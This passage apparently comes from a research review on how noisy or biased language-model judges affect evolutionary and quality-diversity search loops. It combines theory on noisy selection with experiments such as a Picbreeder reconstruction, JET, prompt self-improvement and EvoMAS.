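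Theory often favours keeping the incumbent's original score over rating it again. In *Local Performance of the (1 + 1)-ES in a Noisy Environment*, Arnold and Beyer studied a search with one parent (the incumbent) and one child per step, on a smooth, bowl-shaped problem with very many dimensions. When the parent kept its original score, the search overvalued it, accepted fewer children and stagnated for long periods, but still performed better than the version that scored the parent again at every step.

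Antipov and Doerr (2024), in *Evolutionary Algorithms Are Significantly More Robust to Noise When They Ignore It*, proved a similar result for a puzzle called LeadingOnes. The score of a string of *n* bits is the number of ones before the first zero, and each step flips a random bit. With probability *q*, noise also flips a random bit just before the string gets its score. If the search keeps the parent's old score, it finds the best string in at most about

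(1 + *q*)*n*²/(1 − *q*)²

steps on average. Noise that disturbs half of all evaluations therefore raises this bound from *n*² to 6*n*². If the search scores the parent again each time, it remains efficient only when the noise rate shrinks almost as fast as 1/*n*².

The difference comes from how the search recovers. A string gets a lucky score when noise turns one of its zeros into a one, and the search can then earn that score by making the same change to the string itself. But each time the search rescores the parent, it risks an unlucky score, and a single unlucky score can make it accept a child that has lost most of the progress so far.

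This argument requires a generator that can match the lucky score reasonably soon. *Runtime Analysis of the (μ + 1)-ES in a Homogenous Progress Model* (Lengler and Ravi, 2026) examines a case in which it can't. In the paper's simulations with noise, the average child is five standard deviations worse than its parent, so only about one child in 3.5 million is an improvement. Each item keeps its first noisy score, and the item with the lowest score drops out. Strong noise slowed small populations by several orders of magnitude, and larger populations by much less.

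Without noise, a population of one was best, and the ideal size grew with the noise. This is probably because an item that scores well by luck takes up only one place in a larger population, so the others can still produce offspring. Lengler and Ravi's proofs cover only the noise-free case, so they don't yet know whether the advantage of larger populations lasts. Their generator is also far worse than one would hope a language model to be.

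### Questioning what is already in the archive

A quality-diversity archive, like the grid of stories in *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, keeps the highest-scoring candidate in each cell. If 100 equally good candidates have landed in one cell and the judge's error has a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the winning score is on average 1.5 points too high. A new candidate that is truly 0.6 points better than the others has only about an 8% chance of beating that score. *Extract-QD Framework* (Flageat, Huber and colleagues, 2025) describes the same process, in which candidates with lucky scores can be replaced only by candidates with even luckier ones.

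Flageat and Cully (2023), in *Uncertain Quality-Diversity*, measured the damage from noisy scores in four simulated robot tasks. They ran MAP-Elites, the standard grid algorithm, and then tested each item in the final archive 512 more times to find its real performance. On one walking task, MAP-Elites produced a worse archive than a method that generated candidates entirely at random. Refining earlier items had produced many similar candidates, and the grid kept the ones with lucky scores.

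Scoring every new candidate several times before admission didn't reliably solve the problem. On two of the tasks it did no better than MAP-Elites, and its archives there covered fewer kinds of behaviour. Flageat and Cully suggest that the stricter test rejected early solutions that worked only some of the time but could have led to better ones. Admitting such solutions and retesting them later worked better. Their Archive-sampling method retests everything in the archive in every generation, averages the results, and keeps reserve items in each cell in case the leading one scored well by chance.

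Testing the whole archive takes more evaluations as it grows. Flageat and colleagues propose Extract-ME, which uses a fixed quarter of its evaluations on archived items, mostly those ranked highest in their cells. With 128 evaluations per generation, 32 go to archived items and 96 to new candidates. Extract-ME matched or outperformed the best earlier method on each of the standard tasks they tried.

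These robots had noisy sensors or starting positions, so repeated tests revealed their true average performance. With a language model as the judge, the same schedule of repeated tests would remove items that scored well by luck, but not items that the judge consistently overrates.

A loop can also avoid stored scores by comparing the old and new items directly, as QD-Rec does. The old item then risks being replaced at each new comparison. If an excellent recommendation wins 90% of its comparisons, it has a 35% chance of surviving ten. Keeping several items per cell, or moving a defeated item to a reserve list, would reduce that loss.

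### Worthwhile items and their descendants

An admission check gives only a yes or a no, so its effect depends on how many good and bad candidates it lets through. Suppose 60% of the children of worthwhile items are worthwhile themselves, compared with 20% of the children of other items. If a share *x* of the parents is worthwhile, the share among their children is

*g* = 0.6*x* + 0.2(1 − *x*) = 0.2 + 0.4*x*

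If the judge admits a fraction *a* of the worthwhile children and a fraction *b* of the others, the worthwhile share of the admitted batch is

*x*′ = *ag* / (*ag* + *b*(1 − *g*))

When each admitted batch replaces the last, repeating this calculation gives the share at which the search settles. The table's last column assumes much stronger inheritance, where 95% of the children of worthwhile items are worthwhile, compared with 2% of the children of other items.

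| Judge admits | Settles at (60% and 20%) | Settles at (95% and 2%) |
|---|---|---|
| 86% of good, 14% of bad | 88% | 99% |
| 60% of good, 40% of bad | 50% | 90% |
| Half of each (a coin toss) | 33% | 29% |

The 86% is an assumed accuracy, not the similar rate at which Yagubyan's judges repeated their usual verdicts.

In this model, judging errors accumulate only up to a limit. The best of these judges raises the share of worthwhile items from zero to 87% in three generations. Even if a coin toss replaces the judge, the share doesn't fall to zero, because ordinary items keep producing some worthwhile children.

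Inheritance can matter more than the judge's accuracy. The 60/40 judge does better with strong inheritance than the 86/14 judge does with weak inheritance. When children closely resemble their parents, a line of descent has to pass the check many times, and many weak tests add up to a strong one. This is slow, since the 60/40 judge needs about nine generations to get from 29% to 85%. The errors must also be independent from one generation to the next, because later tests add nothing if the judge misjudges a whole line for the same reason each time.

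The result changes if ordinary items never have worthwhile children, because a quality then can't return once it has disappeared. While the quality is rare, each generation multiplies its share by about 0.6*a*/*b*. This factor is 3.7 for the 86/14 judge, so the quality spreads. For the 60/40 judge it is 0.9, so the quality dies out even though the judge is right more often than wrong.

Theory on evolutionary algorithms describes similar thresholds. *On Proportions of Fit Individuals in Population of Evolutionary Algorithm* (2015) models searches in which each generation replaces the previous one. *Does Comma Selection Help To Cope With Local Optima* (2020) explains that when selection is too weak, algorithms that can discard their best solutions can lose good solutions faster than they find them. For a broad class of these algorithms, the time to find the best solution then grows exponentially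 with the size of the problem.

Strong enough selection prevents this even when the judge is noisy. *Already Moderate Population Sizes Provably Yield Strong Robustness to Noise* (2024) describes an earlier proof about a search that creates each new candidate by drawing two parents at random and varying the one that scores better. This search tolerates noise in a constant fraction of its evaluations with hardly any loss of speed. However, the population may have to be large. *Evolutionary Algorithms for Solving Unconstrained, Constrained and Multi-objective Noisy Combinatorial Optimisation Problems* (2021) gives a guarantee for one such search that requires the population to grow in proportion to the variance of the noise.

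An archive that never deletes anything keeps every worthwhile item it admits. If the loop picks parents at random from the whole archive, the worthwhile share moves towards the same levels as in the table, but more slowly. Suppose an archive starts with 100 worthwhile items, and each generation produces 100 children, half of which are admitted by coin toss. After ten generations, 57% of the archive is still worthwhile, compared with 33% when each batch replaces the last.

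The same inertia preserves early mistakes. If the archive instead starts with 100 dull items and the judge admits 86% of good candidates and 14% of bad ones, only 45% of the archive is worthwhile after five generations, compared with 88% for a search that replaces each batch. A kept item may also go unused, because its chance of becoming a parent shrinks as the archive grows.

Neither kind of archive can contain an item that the judge never admits. If rejections are random, the generator may get another chance to have a similar item admitted. A judge that rejects 40% of such items independently would reject three in a row only 6% of the time. If the judge rejects them because it is biased against that kind of item, further attempts won't help.

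### A preference that children inherit

Now suppose that half the items in a population share a style, such as long descriptions, and that children always inherit their parent's style. The loop fills each place in the next generation by drawing two items at random and making a child of whichever one the judge prefers. All the items are equally interesting, but the judge picks the favoured style in 55% of comparisons between the two styles. If *p* is the style's current share, its share in the next generation is

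*p*′ = *p*² + 2*p*(1 − *p*) × 0.55 = *p* + 0.1*p*(1 − *p*)

The share rises from 50% to 52.5% after one generation, 73% after ten and about 89% after 20. A style that starts at 1% takes just under 50 generations to reach half the population. A judge with this bias would look almost neutral in any single comparison. The five-point lean is about the size of the family preference that Awuni and colleagues' results imply.

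A majority vote can make this worse because it removes random error that had been hiding part of the bias. If each verdict independently has a 55% chance of favouring the style, a majority of three favours it 57.5% of the time, and the style reaches 96% after 20 generations.

Chance alone can also spread a style in a small population. Gulayeva, Borrego-Díaz and Sancho-Caparrini (2025), in *Analysis of selection noise in genetic algorithms*, review ways to measure this effect, known as genetic drift. If the judge chooses by coin toss in a population of 20, the chance that two randomly drawn items differ in style falls by a twentieth of its value each generation, to 36% of its original value after 20 generations. Comparing several runs can distinguish drift from bias, because a bias pushes every run towards the same style, while the style that spreads by drift varies between runs.

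New variation can limit the effect of the bias. If 1% of children switch to the other style, the favoured one levels off at 91% instead of taking over, and if 10% switch, it levels off at 60%. The generator therefore partly determines how far a biased judge can narrow an archive. A generator from the same model family as the judge might well have the same preference, in which case its changes would reinforce the judge's bias.

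### Which errors a search passes on

The models differ in what happens to an error after the verdict. Suppose merit accounts for 50% of the variance in a judge's ratings, an irrelevant but heritable feature for 10%, and random error for 40%. The loop keeps the best of four candidates, and its children inherit both its merit and the feature. If we measure everything in standard deviations of the ratings, the winner's average lead of 1.03 consists of

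0.51 (merit) + 0.10 (feature) + 0.41 (luck)

Merit and the irrelevant feature pass to the children, but luck affects only one rating. If each generation brings the same amount of new variation, merit rises by about 10.3 over 20 generations and the irrelevant feature by about 2.1, while the winner's luck is still only 0.41. Random error contributed much more than the feature to the first verdict, but less to the final result.

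Repeated trials would put this judge's reliability at 0.6, because it responds to the feature as consistently as it responds to merit. The earlier estimate of 0.78σ per generation also fails to separate the two responses.

The balance also changes if merit stops varying, for instance because every candidate is about as good as the generator can make it. The feature then rises by 0.15 per generation instead of 0.10, because differences in merit no longer influence the judge's choices, and ratings keep rising although merit does not. *Stability of equilibria in discrete-time modified-gradient systems and the multivariate breeder's equation* (2026) applies the breeder's equation for several traits to evolutionary algorithms and shows that progress in one direction can stop short of the best value if variation in that direction disappears too quickly.

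*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about a different loop, in which a model is repeatedly trained on its own output after a verifier has filtered it. The paper proves its main result for linear regression, a simple statistical model. The estimates converge to the truth if the verifier is unbiased. If it is slightly biased, they can improve at first, because filtering reduces random error, but then level off or get worse as the verifier's bias replaces what the original data contributed. A strong bias makes them worse over time.

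Random errors therefore average out if they are independent, if good items get further chances and if the loop doesn't preserve lucky scores. Quality levels off at a lower value when new mistakes enter as fast as selection removes old ones, as in the admission model. Random errors can keep lowering quality when nearly every candidate is harmful and the loop has no margin or stored score to stop the decline. The effect of a consistent bias grows when children inherit the feature the judge favours, until new variation balances it or the feature can't increase further.

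A designer can check whether an error is heritable by having people rate a sample of parents and their children. If the judge overrates some parents and also overrates their children, the loop is passing the error on.

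## Experiments on running loops

The theory predicts that a judge's random errors can fade over the generations while its consistent preferences build up. Few experiments test this in a loop over many generations, and fewer still use anything like a judge of interestingness. The reconstruction of Picbreeder by Earle and colleagues comes closest to open-ended search, but the model is prompted to evolve images that resemble familiar objects, so it selects for recognisable images rather than interesting ones.

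### Random choices in Picbreeder

Each run lasted 2,000 sessions, and every session added one image to the archive. Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the images. To test whether adding randomness would improve exploration, the researchers replaced some of its choices within sessions with random actions, usually a random pick from the 15 images on the screen. At a rate of 25%, about five of the 20 or so choices in a session were random. The researchers ran each setting six times.

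The archives were measured in four ways. The recognisability score measures how closely the best-matching image in the archive resembles each of 1,824 common objects. For visual coverage, a program picks 100 images as different from one another as possible, then measures how far the archive extends beyond them. Semantic coverage applies the same method to captions of the images. Tree balance is higher when later images descend evenly from many earlier ones.

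| Choices made at random | Recognisability | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage | Tree balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 | 0.235 |
| 25% | 0.088 | 0.638 | 0.717 | 0.249 |
| 50% | 0.085 | 0.633 | 0.709 | 0.260 |
| 75% | 0.084 | 0.639 | 0.706 | 0.303 |
| All choices within sessions | 0.082 | 0.610 | 0.700 | 0.275 |
| All decisions of every kind | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 | 0.540 |
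| Human archive | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 | 0.363 |

Visual coverage rose from 0.614 to 0.638 when a quarter of the choices were random, and the images stayed just as recognisable. The gain is probably real, because it is about two and a half standard errors and the 50% and 75% settings had similar coverage. At these higher rates, the images became harder to recognise. When every choice within sessions was random, visual coverage fell back to 0.610.

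Without added randomness, the model's archives were no more visually varied than archives built entirely by random choices. But their images were more recognisable, closing most of the gap between the random archives and the human one. Earle and colleagues found dozens of slight variations on the same shape in the model's archives, including many foxes and fishbones. Such repetition barely affects the visual coverage score, because about a hundred very different images are enough for a high score, whatever the other 1,900 look like.

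The human archive was better than the model's on all four measures. The model's archives had low tree balance, which means that it kept starting new sessions from the same few images. People also took larger steps between published images. They bred a car from a frog, while one of the model's lines went from an abstract bird to a car seat, a dashboard, a hood ornament and then a car. The conditions differed, however. People could end a session whenever they liked, and half of their sessions lasted 11 generations or fewer. In early tests, models with the same freedom published one minor variation after another, so the researchers fixed the length of the model's sessions at 20 generations.

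### Memory and personalities

In the standard setting, the model sees the current images and one previous step. Removing that step lowered visual coverage to 0.527, well below the fully random archives, because the model kept publishing duplicates. Showing the model more previous steps didn't help either. Coverage was 0.583 with two steps and 0.512 with ten. Several of the ten-step runs filled up with nearly photographic images of soda cans seen from above.

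Coverage recovered to 0.595 when the model had access to its whole session. In those runs the prompt also included an instruction not to publish redundant images, which may explain more of the recovery than memory does. These changes to the prompt shifted coverage by up to 0.1, about four times as much as making a quarter of the choices at random.

Giving the model different personalities worked better than adding randomness. Another model wrote 1,000 short character descriptions, such as a weary soldier or someone searching for the yellow of a lemon rind, and each session drew one at random from a pool. A pool of ten made little difference to coverage. With 100, visual coverage rose to 0.659, and with 1,000 it reached 0.665, without reducing recognisability. Tree balance doubled to about 0.48.

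Earle and colleagues suggest that in a small pool, each personality keeps finding its own earlier images in the archive and making more like them. One personality looking for the red of terracotta clay published a long series of almost identical red squares. In a large pool, a session rarely finds images by its own personality, so it has to develop something that a different personality liked.

The archives from 1,000 personalities also scored slightly above the human archive on semantic coverage, at 0.734, but that score may be inflated. Between 10% and 20% of their images were dense abstract patterns that rarely appeared in other settings. The researchers think these patterns may act like adversarial images, which exploit quirks of a vision model. If the captioning model describes each pattern as something different, the archive looks more varied than it is.

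Using a newer model didn't solve the problem. Gemini 3 Pro produced less recognisable archives than Gemini 2.5 Pro and returned to mushrooms particularly often.

### Added randomness and judge error

The added randomness affected every choice equally, so it could replace a clear favourite with the worst of 15 images. A judge's random errors fall mostly on close calls, where choosing the second-best candidate makes little difference. The 25% result is therefore not evidence that a judge with a 25% error rate is better than an accurate one.

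Even with no added randomness, Gemini's choices varied by chance, and nobody measured how often it would have picked the same image twice. The experiment added noise to these choices but never reduced the noise already there, for example by taking a majority vote.

The random choices affected not only selection but also, in some cases, the strength or type of mutation. Earle and colleagues note that a run of random choices works much like one very large mutation, so part of the gain in coverage could come from bigger steps.

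Finally, even when every choice within sessions was random, the model still chose which archived image to start from and rated the archive. That probably explains why the images remained slightly more recognisable than in the fully random runs. It also explains why 25% randomness hardly changed tree balance, since the randomness never overrode the model's preferences among the archived images.

The result does fit the theory in one respect. If the model's consistent preferences were narrowing the archive, some randomness would weaken them.

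### Narrowing without any selection

An archive can also narrow because the generator produces little variety. This isn't a concern in Picbreeder, where variations come from random changes to small neural networks. But in most of the loops in this field, a language model writes the candidates. *Mutation Without Variation* (Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky, 2026) tested such a generator without a judge. Over 300 steps, a model repeatedly rewrote a short program for controlling an agent on a grid, starting each time from the latest valid version.

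Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite wrote 150 of these chains using 50 different prompts, and 71% of the chains contained fewer than 100 different programs. The typical chain contained only about ten program structures, if we ignore details such as whether the agent looks left or right. A conventional method that replaces random parts of the program with random code produced about 270 different programs and 143 structures in the same number of steps.

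The number of structures in a chain depended heavily on the wording of the instruction. Chains averaged 140 structures when the instruction asked for a program with "exploratory modifications" and 1.7 when it asked for "a small mutation". The number also varied with the model generating the programs. Claude Sonnet 4 produced as few as 6 programs, all with the same structure, while GPT-5 Mini with reasoning produced up to 301 programs with 225 structures. The comparison of models used only one chain per prompt, and the programming language was tiny, so the exact ranking may not carry over to other tasks.

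Ishida and colleagues suggested that QD-Rec's novelty check explains why the diversity of its archive levels off, but a writer that keeps repeating the same few reasons could have a similar effect. Running the loop once with random admission would help separate the two explanations. If diversity levels off just as early, the judge is probably not the main cause.

### Novelty judges in program search

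Two studies tested what a novelty judge adds to a search for better programs. Both measured success by an exact score for the task, not by the judge's ratings.

Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) used a two-stage novelty check in *ShinkaEvolve*. An embedding model first compares a new program with the existing ones in its part of the population. If the highest similarity is above a threshold, such as 0.95, a language model decides whether the new program is meaningfully different. They tested it on circle packing, where the program has to fit 26 circles into a square and maximize the sum of their radii. Rejecting every program above the threshold gave a large improvement over rejecting none. Adding the language model's judgment brought only "marginal improvements".

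That isn't surprising, because the judge had little to decide. It never saw programs below the threshold, so it couldn't reject a dull one that happened to use different code. It could only keep programs that the embedding filter would have discarded. The judge has far more influence in an OMNI-EPIC-style check, where it assesses every candidate. The packing score also doesn't reward variety unless it leads to better packings.

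*Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (Sakarvadia, Ciccone and Raffel, 2026) tested the same kind of check in 12 simple search methods on five tasks, with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge. The checks generally made the programs more diverse but didn't consistently improve the best score. In the travelling salesperson task, which looks for the shortest route through 100 cities, the best routes averaged 1,719 with no filter, 1,777 with the embedding filter at 0.95 and 1,744 with the judge added. On circle packing, the filter alone lowered the average score from 2.44 to 2.19, the opposite of its effect in ShinkaEvolve, and adding the judge raised it to 2.33. All these packing differences are within the uncertainty on the two filtered scores.

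Sakarvadia and colleagues found that the quality of the first 15 candidates predicted a run's eventual success better than the run's diversity did. Even the best runs narrowed over time, but around good solutions. This narrowing does no harm when the aim is a single high score, but it is a failure in open-ended search, so we can't tell from these results whether a novelty judge is worth having there.

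### Final choices and guidance during the search

A judge can pick the wrong candidate at the end of a search, or it can misdirect the search so that better candidates never appear. Teng, Cai and An (2026), in *JET*, measured how much each kind of error hurts the final result. Their judges rated task quality, meaning how well an AI agent had completed a purchase in a simulated online shop. GPT-5.5 used the judge's scores and written comments to repeatedly rewrite the program that controls the agent. The true scores stayed hidden until the search ended.

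One judge followed a fixed rubric. The researchers had improved the other beforehand, by evolving its code and instructions on clothing purchases with known scores. Each judge then guided five searches of 40 rounds on 500 shopping tasks that didn't involve clothes. These are the average true scores, out of 1, for searches that started from a basic program:

| | Fixed-rubric judge | Improved judge |
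|---|---|---|
| Program the judge chose | 0.697 | 0.780 |
| Best program the search produced | 0.705 | 0.780 |

The fixed-rubric judge almost always made a good final choice. A perfect final choice would have added only 0.008 points, closing 9.7% of the gap between the two judges. The rest of the gap came from the better programs that appeared under the improved judge.

That larger share still includes mistakes in selection. On average, the fixed-rubric judge ranked an inferior program first in 17 of the 40 rounds, and the next rewrites started from that program. The judge also gave misleading feedback. In one case, a customer asked for an ivory and blue rug measuring 2 feet 3 inches by 6 feet for under $130, and the agent bought a $100 rug that matched except for its size, 2 by 8 feet. The true score was 0.83. The fixed-rubric judge gave 0.32 and marked down the price as well as the size,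 while the improved judge gave 0.83 and marked down only the size. In a separate comparison, withholding the improved judge's written comments lowered the average from 0.698 to 0.658.

Five searches per judge is a small sample. The gap of 0.083 is about two and a half standard errors, and a similar gap of 0.091 appeared on tasks that neither search had used. When the search started from a program that was already good at buying clothes, the gap shrank to 0.036, which could be due to chance.

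Teng and colleagues repeated the experiment with a robotics task in which a program pushes a T-shaped block onto a target. The improved judge ended up calculating the true score exactly. It averaged 0.768, compared with 0.620 for the fixed rubric. Based on the published figures, perfect final selection would have closed about a fifth of this gap.

People who check verdicts on a finished archive would therefore miss most of the damage from the judge's errors in searches like these. They could find mediocre candidates that the judge accepted, but not the candidates that would have descended from those it rejected. The damage may be smaller in a search that keeps many parents in its archive than in these searches, which built on one program at a time.

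### Inflated scores with exact marking

Hu and Tang ran their self-improvement loops without a model judge. Qwen models rewrote their own instructions, and a program marked their answers to questions with known solutions. The score measures task quality, and its error comes mainly from using a small set of questions. In each generation, the model wrote four new instructions, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction on 16, 64 or 256 questions. Another 600 questions that the loop never used gave a much better estimate of the real accuracy.

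The main study had eight runs per setting and hypotheses fixed in advance. Final scores were 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On one task, sorting bank customers' queries, the recorded score in loops with 16 questions rose by an average of 12.5 points, while real accuracy fell by 0.6.

Because these loops used the same questions in every generation, the judge's error behaves more like a lasting bias towards some irrelevant feature than like inconsistency between calls.

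Measuring with more questions sometimes led to better results. On a task that sorts questions into 50 types, going from 16 questions to 256 raised the real gain from 13.7 to 24.2 points for the smaller model and from 14.0 to 20.4 for the larger one. It made no clear difference on school mathematics, since no version of the loop gained more than about 3 points.

Stricter acceptance rules didn't improve final scores, even though most candidates after the first rewrite were harmful, which is when, in theory, requiring a margin should help. With 16 questions, a rule calibrated on earlier runs ended 2.1 points (standard error 1.1) below the loop that accepted any apparent improvement. Choosing a candidate on half of the questions and confirming it on the other half ended 1.6 points below that loop. On the question-sorting task, a conventional significance test lowered scores by 7.4 and 12.3 points.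 The stricter rules did improve isolated decisions on fresh questions, mainly by accepting fewer changes. Over a whole run, the current instruction's score, inflated by luck, may already have blocked many harmful changes, while the stricter rules also blocked useful ones.

The researchers then looked at GEPA, a widely used tool for improving prompts. On the question-sorting task, with the same budget of 2,250 scoring calls, it found 91 programs when it scored them on 16 questions and 9 when it used 256. The real gains were almost equal, at 18.5 and 19.0 points. But scoring on 16 questions was noisy, and the tool's own score overstated the gain by 26.5 points.

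Hu and Tang propose keeping the loop unchanged and measuring its progress separately. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions cut the typical error in the reported gain from 15.5 to 5.7 points. For an open-ended loop, people or an unrelated judge could similarly compare early and late samples from the archive.

### Candidates that were lucky once

In the loops that Hu and Tang studied, the questions were the main source of error. Language-model agents add another, because the same agent can succeed on one attempt and fail on the next. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) compared a search that gives each candidate one attempt at its validation tasks with one that averages 16 attempts per candidate. With only one attempt, an ordinary candidate occasionally gets a very high score by luck, such as 80%, and takes the lead. Later candidates can't beat that score, and the search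 stalls within four rounds. The theory predicts this lock-in, which occurred here in a search for task success.

McAndrews (2026), in *Feedback Over Form*, reports a related problem in a search for ways to combine small language models into code-writing pipelines. Each pipeline's score was the number of programming problems it solved, minus a small penalty for complexity. Each generation had 20 pipelines, and each pipeline attempted the same 25 problems once. McAndrews concludes that evaluating a pipeline only once selects lucky candidates and inflates results by 5% to 7%.

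The figures behind that estimate are weaker evidence than they seem. They compare a single run on 164 problems with the average of five runs. The best evolved pipeline solved 106 problems in the single run and 98.2 on average. But the score of a model working alone also fell, from 82 to 76.6, and selection during the search can't explain that drop because no search had selected that model.

The pipeline that eventually did best solved 21 of its 25 problems (84%) during the search but averaged only 60% on the full set. The researcher had balanced the samples of 25 for difficulty, so easy questions probably don't explain much of the difference. When 20 pipelines are each scored on 25 problems, luck is likely to contribute a good deal to the highest score.

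McAndrews didn't run a search with several attempts per pipeline, so we don't know how much the lucky choices hurt the results. One search removed most of the randomness by setting the temperature to zero. Its best pipeline averaged 89.8 problems, fewer than the 93.8 and 98.2 from the two searches with random sampling. This shows that steadier scores don't guarantee a better result, but it can't show that noise was useful, because there was only one search per setting and the final tests put the randomness back.

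### Searches that a model judge guided successfully

*Evolution without an Oracle* (Zhao, Yang et al., 2025) shows that a loop can improve its candidates with a language model as the only source of scores. Its system, MADE, rates task quality. It splits a request into requirements that can be checked separately, such as whether a chart is a scatter plot and whether it has a title. GPT-4o answers yes or no for each requirement, and a candidate's score is the share it meets. GPT-4.1-nano then revises the better candidates using the judge's comments.

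On a set of software projects, the best of the first four candidates met 48.5% of the requirements, counting a requirement only if the ones it depended on were also met. This rose to 61.9% after three rounds of selection and revision. The share of projects that met every requirement fell from 3.6% to 1.8% (probably a difference of one project), so the gains were in partial completion.

The judge was also consistent. When it scored charts repeatedly at a high temperature, the reliability of a single score was 0.895, compared with 0.58 and 0.77 for Yagubyan's judges. Specific questions may explain the higher reliability, but the charts may also have varied more in quality than the answers Yagubyan's judges scored. Zhao, Yang and colleagues didn't run the loop with one overall score in place of the separate requirements, so the experiment can't show how much the requirements contributed.

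A single attempt by GPT-4.1-mini at the chart-drawing tasks scored 46.2 out of 100. The loop reached 54.3 when it passed on only the judge's scores, and 59.9 when it also passed on the judge's written comments. As in JET, the judge was useful for more than choosing among candidates. On another benchmark the average score rose from 4.28 to 4.90 out of 5, but the judge that guided the search also gave the final scores, so part of the gain may come from candidates being fitted to that judge's preferences.

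Three rounds are too few for slow errors to show. In the earlier example of a judge with a slight preference for one style, that style's share grows from 50% to 57% after three generations and reaches 89% after 20. Interestingness is also harder to split into checkable requirements than chart quality. It is easy to check whether a chart has a title, but a list of features that make a theorem interesting would be another formula for the search to exploit.

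*Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (2025) describes a longer search for neural-network designs, in which a model judge's rating of each design counts towards the design's score. The rest of the score comes from performance and levels off for good designs, so the judge's rating has more influence late in the run. The judge's ratings rose steadily throughout, which the paper takes as evidence that the search moved on to more principled and refined designs. The ratings would also rise if the designs were adapting to the judge's preferences, and only ratings from people or an unrelated judge could distinguish the two explanations.

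### Varying the judge's reliability

The most direct test would run the same loop with judges of different reliability and compare the archives after many generations. No one seems to have published such an experiment for a loop driven by interestingness. *EvoMAS* (2026) includes a version for task quality. It evolves teams of AI agents and repeats the search with three different judges:

| | Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Claude 4 Sonnet | Qwen3-235B |
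|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning: judge's agreement with correct verdicts | 95.4% | 93.0% | 90.4% |
| Reasoning: final accuracy | 50.4% | 49.1% | 47.3% |
| Software repair: judge's agreement with correct verdicts | 97.2% | 96.6% | 92.8% |
| Software repair: problems solved | 64.4% | 63.8% | 62.4% |

In EvoMAS, better judges led to better teams on both tasks, but the best and worst judges differed by only 3.1 and 2.0 points. All three judges were right more than 90% of the time, partly because failures such as tool errors are easy to spot. Judges of interestingness can be much less accurate, as Gangloff's test with close variants of theorems showed, so the small losses in EvoMAS can't be extrapolated to them.

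Researchers could run the missing experiment on the rebuilt Picbreeder by asking the model for each choice several times, comparing runs that use one answer with runs that use the majority answer, and having people rate the resulting archives. Earle and colleagues put the cost of one run with full memory and about 10,000 images at around $10,000, and a fair comparison would need several runs for each setting.
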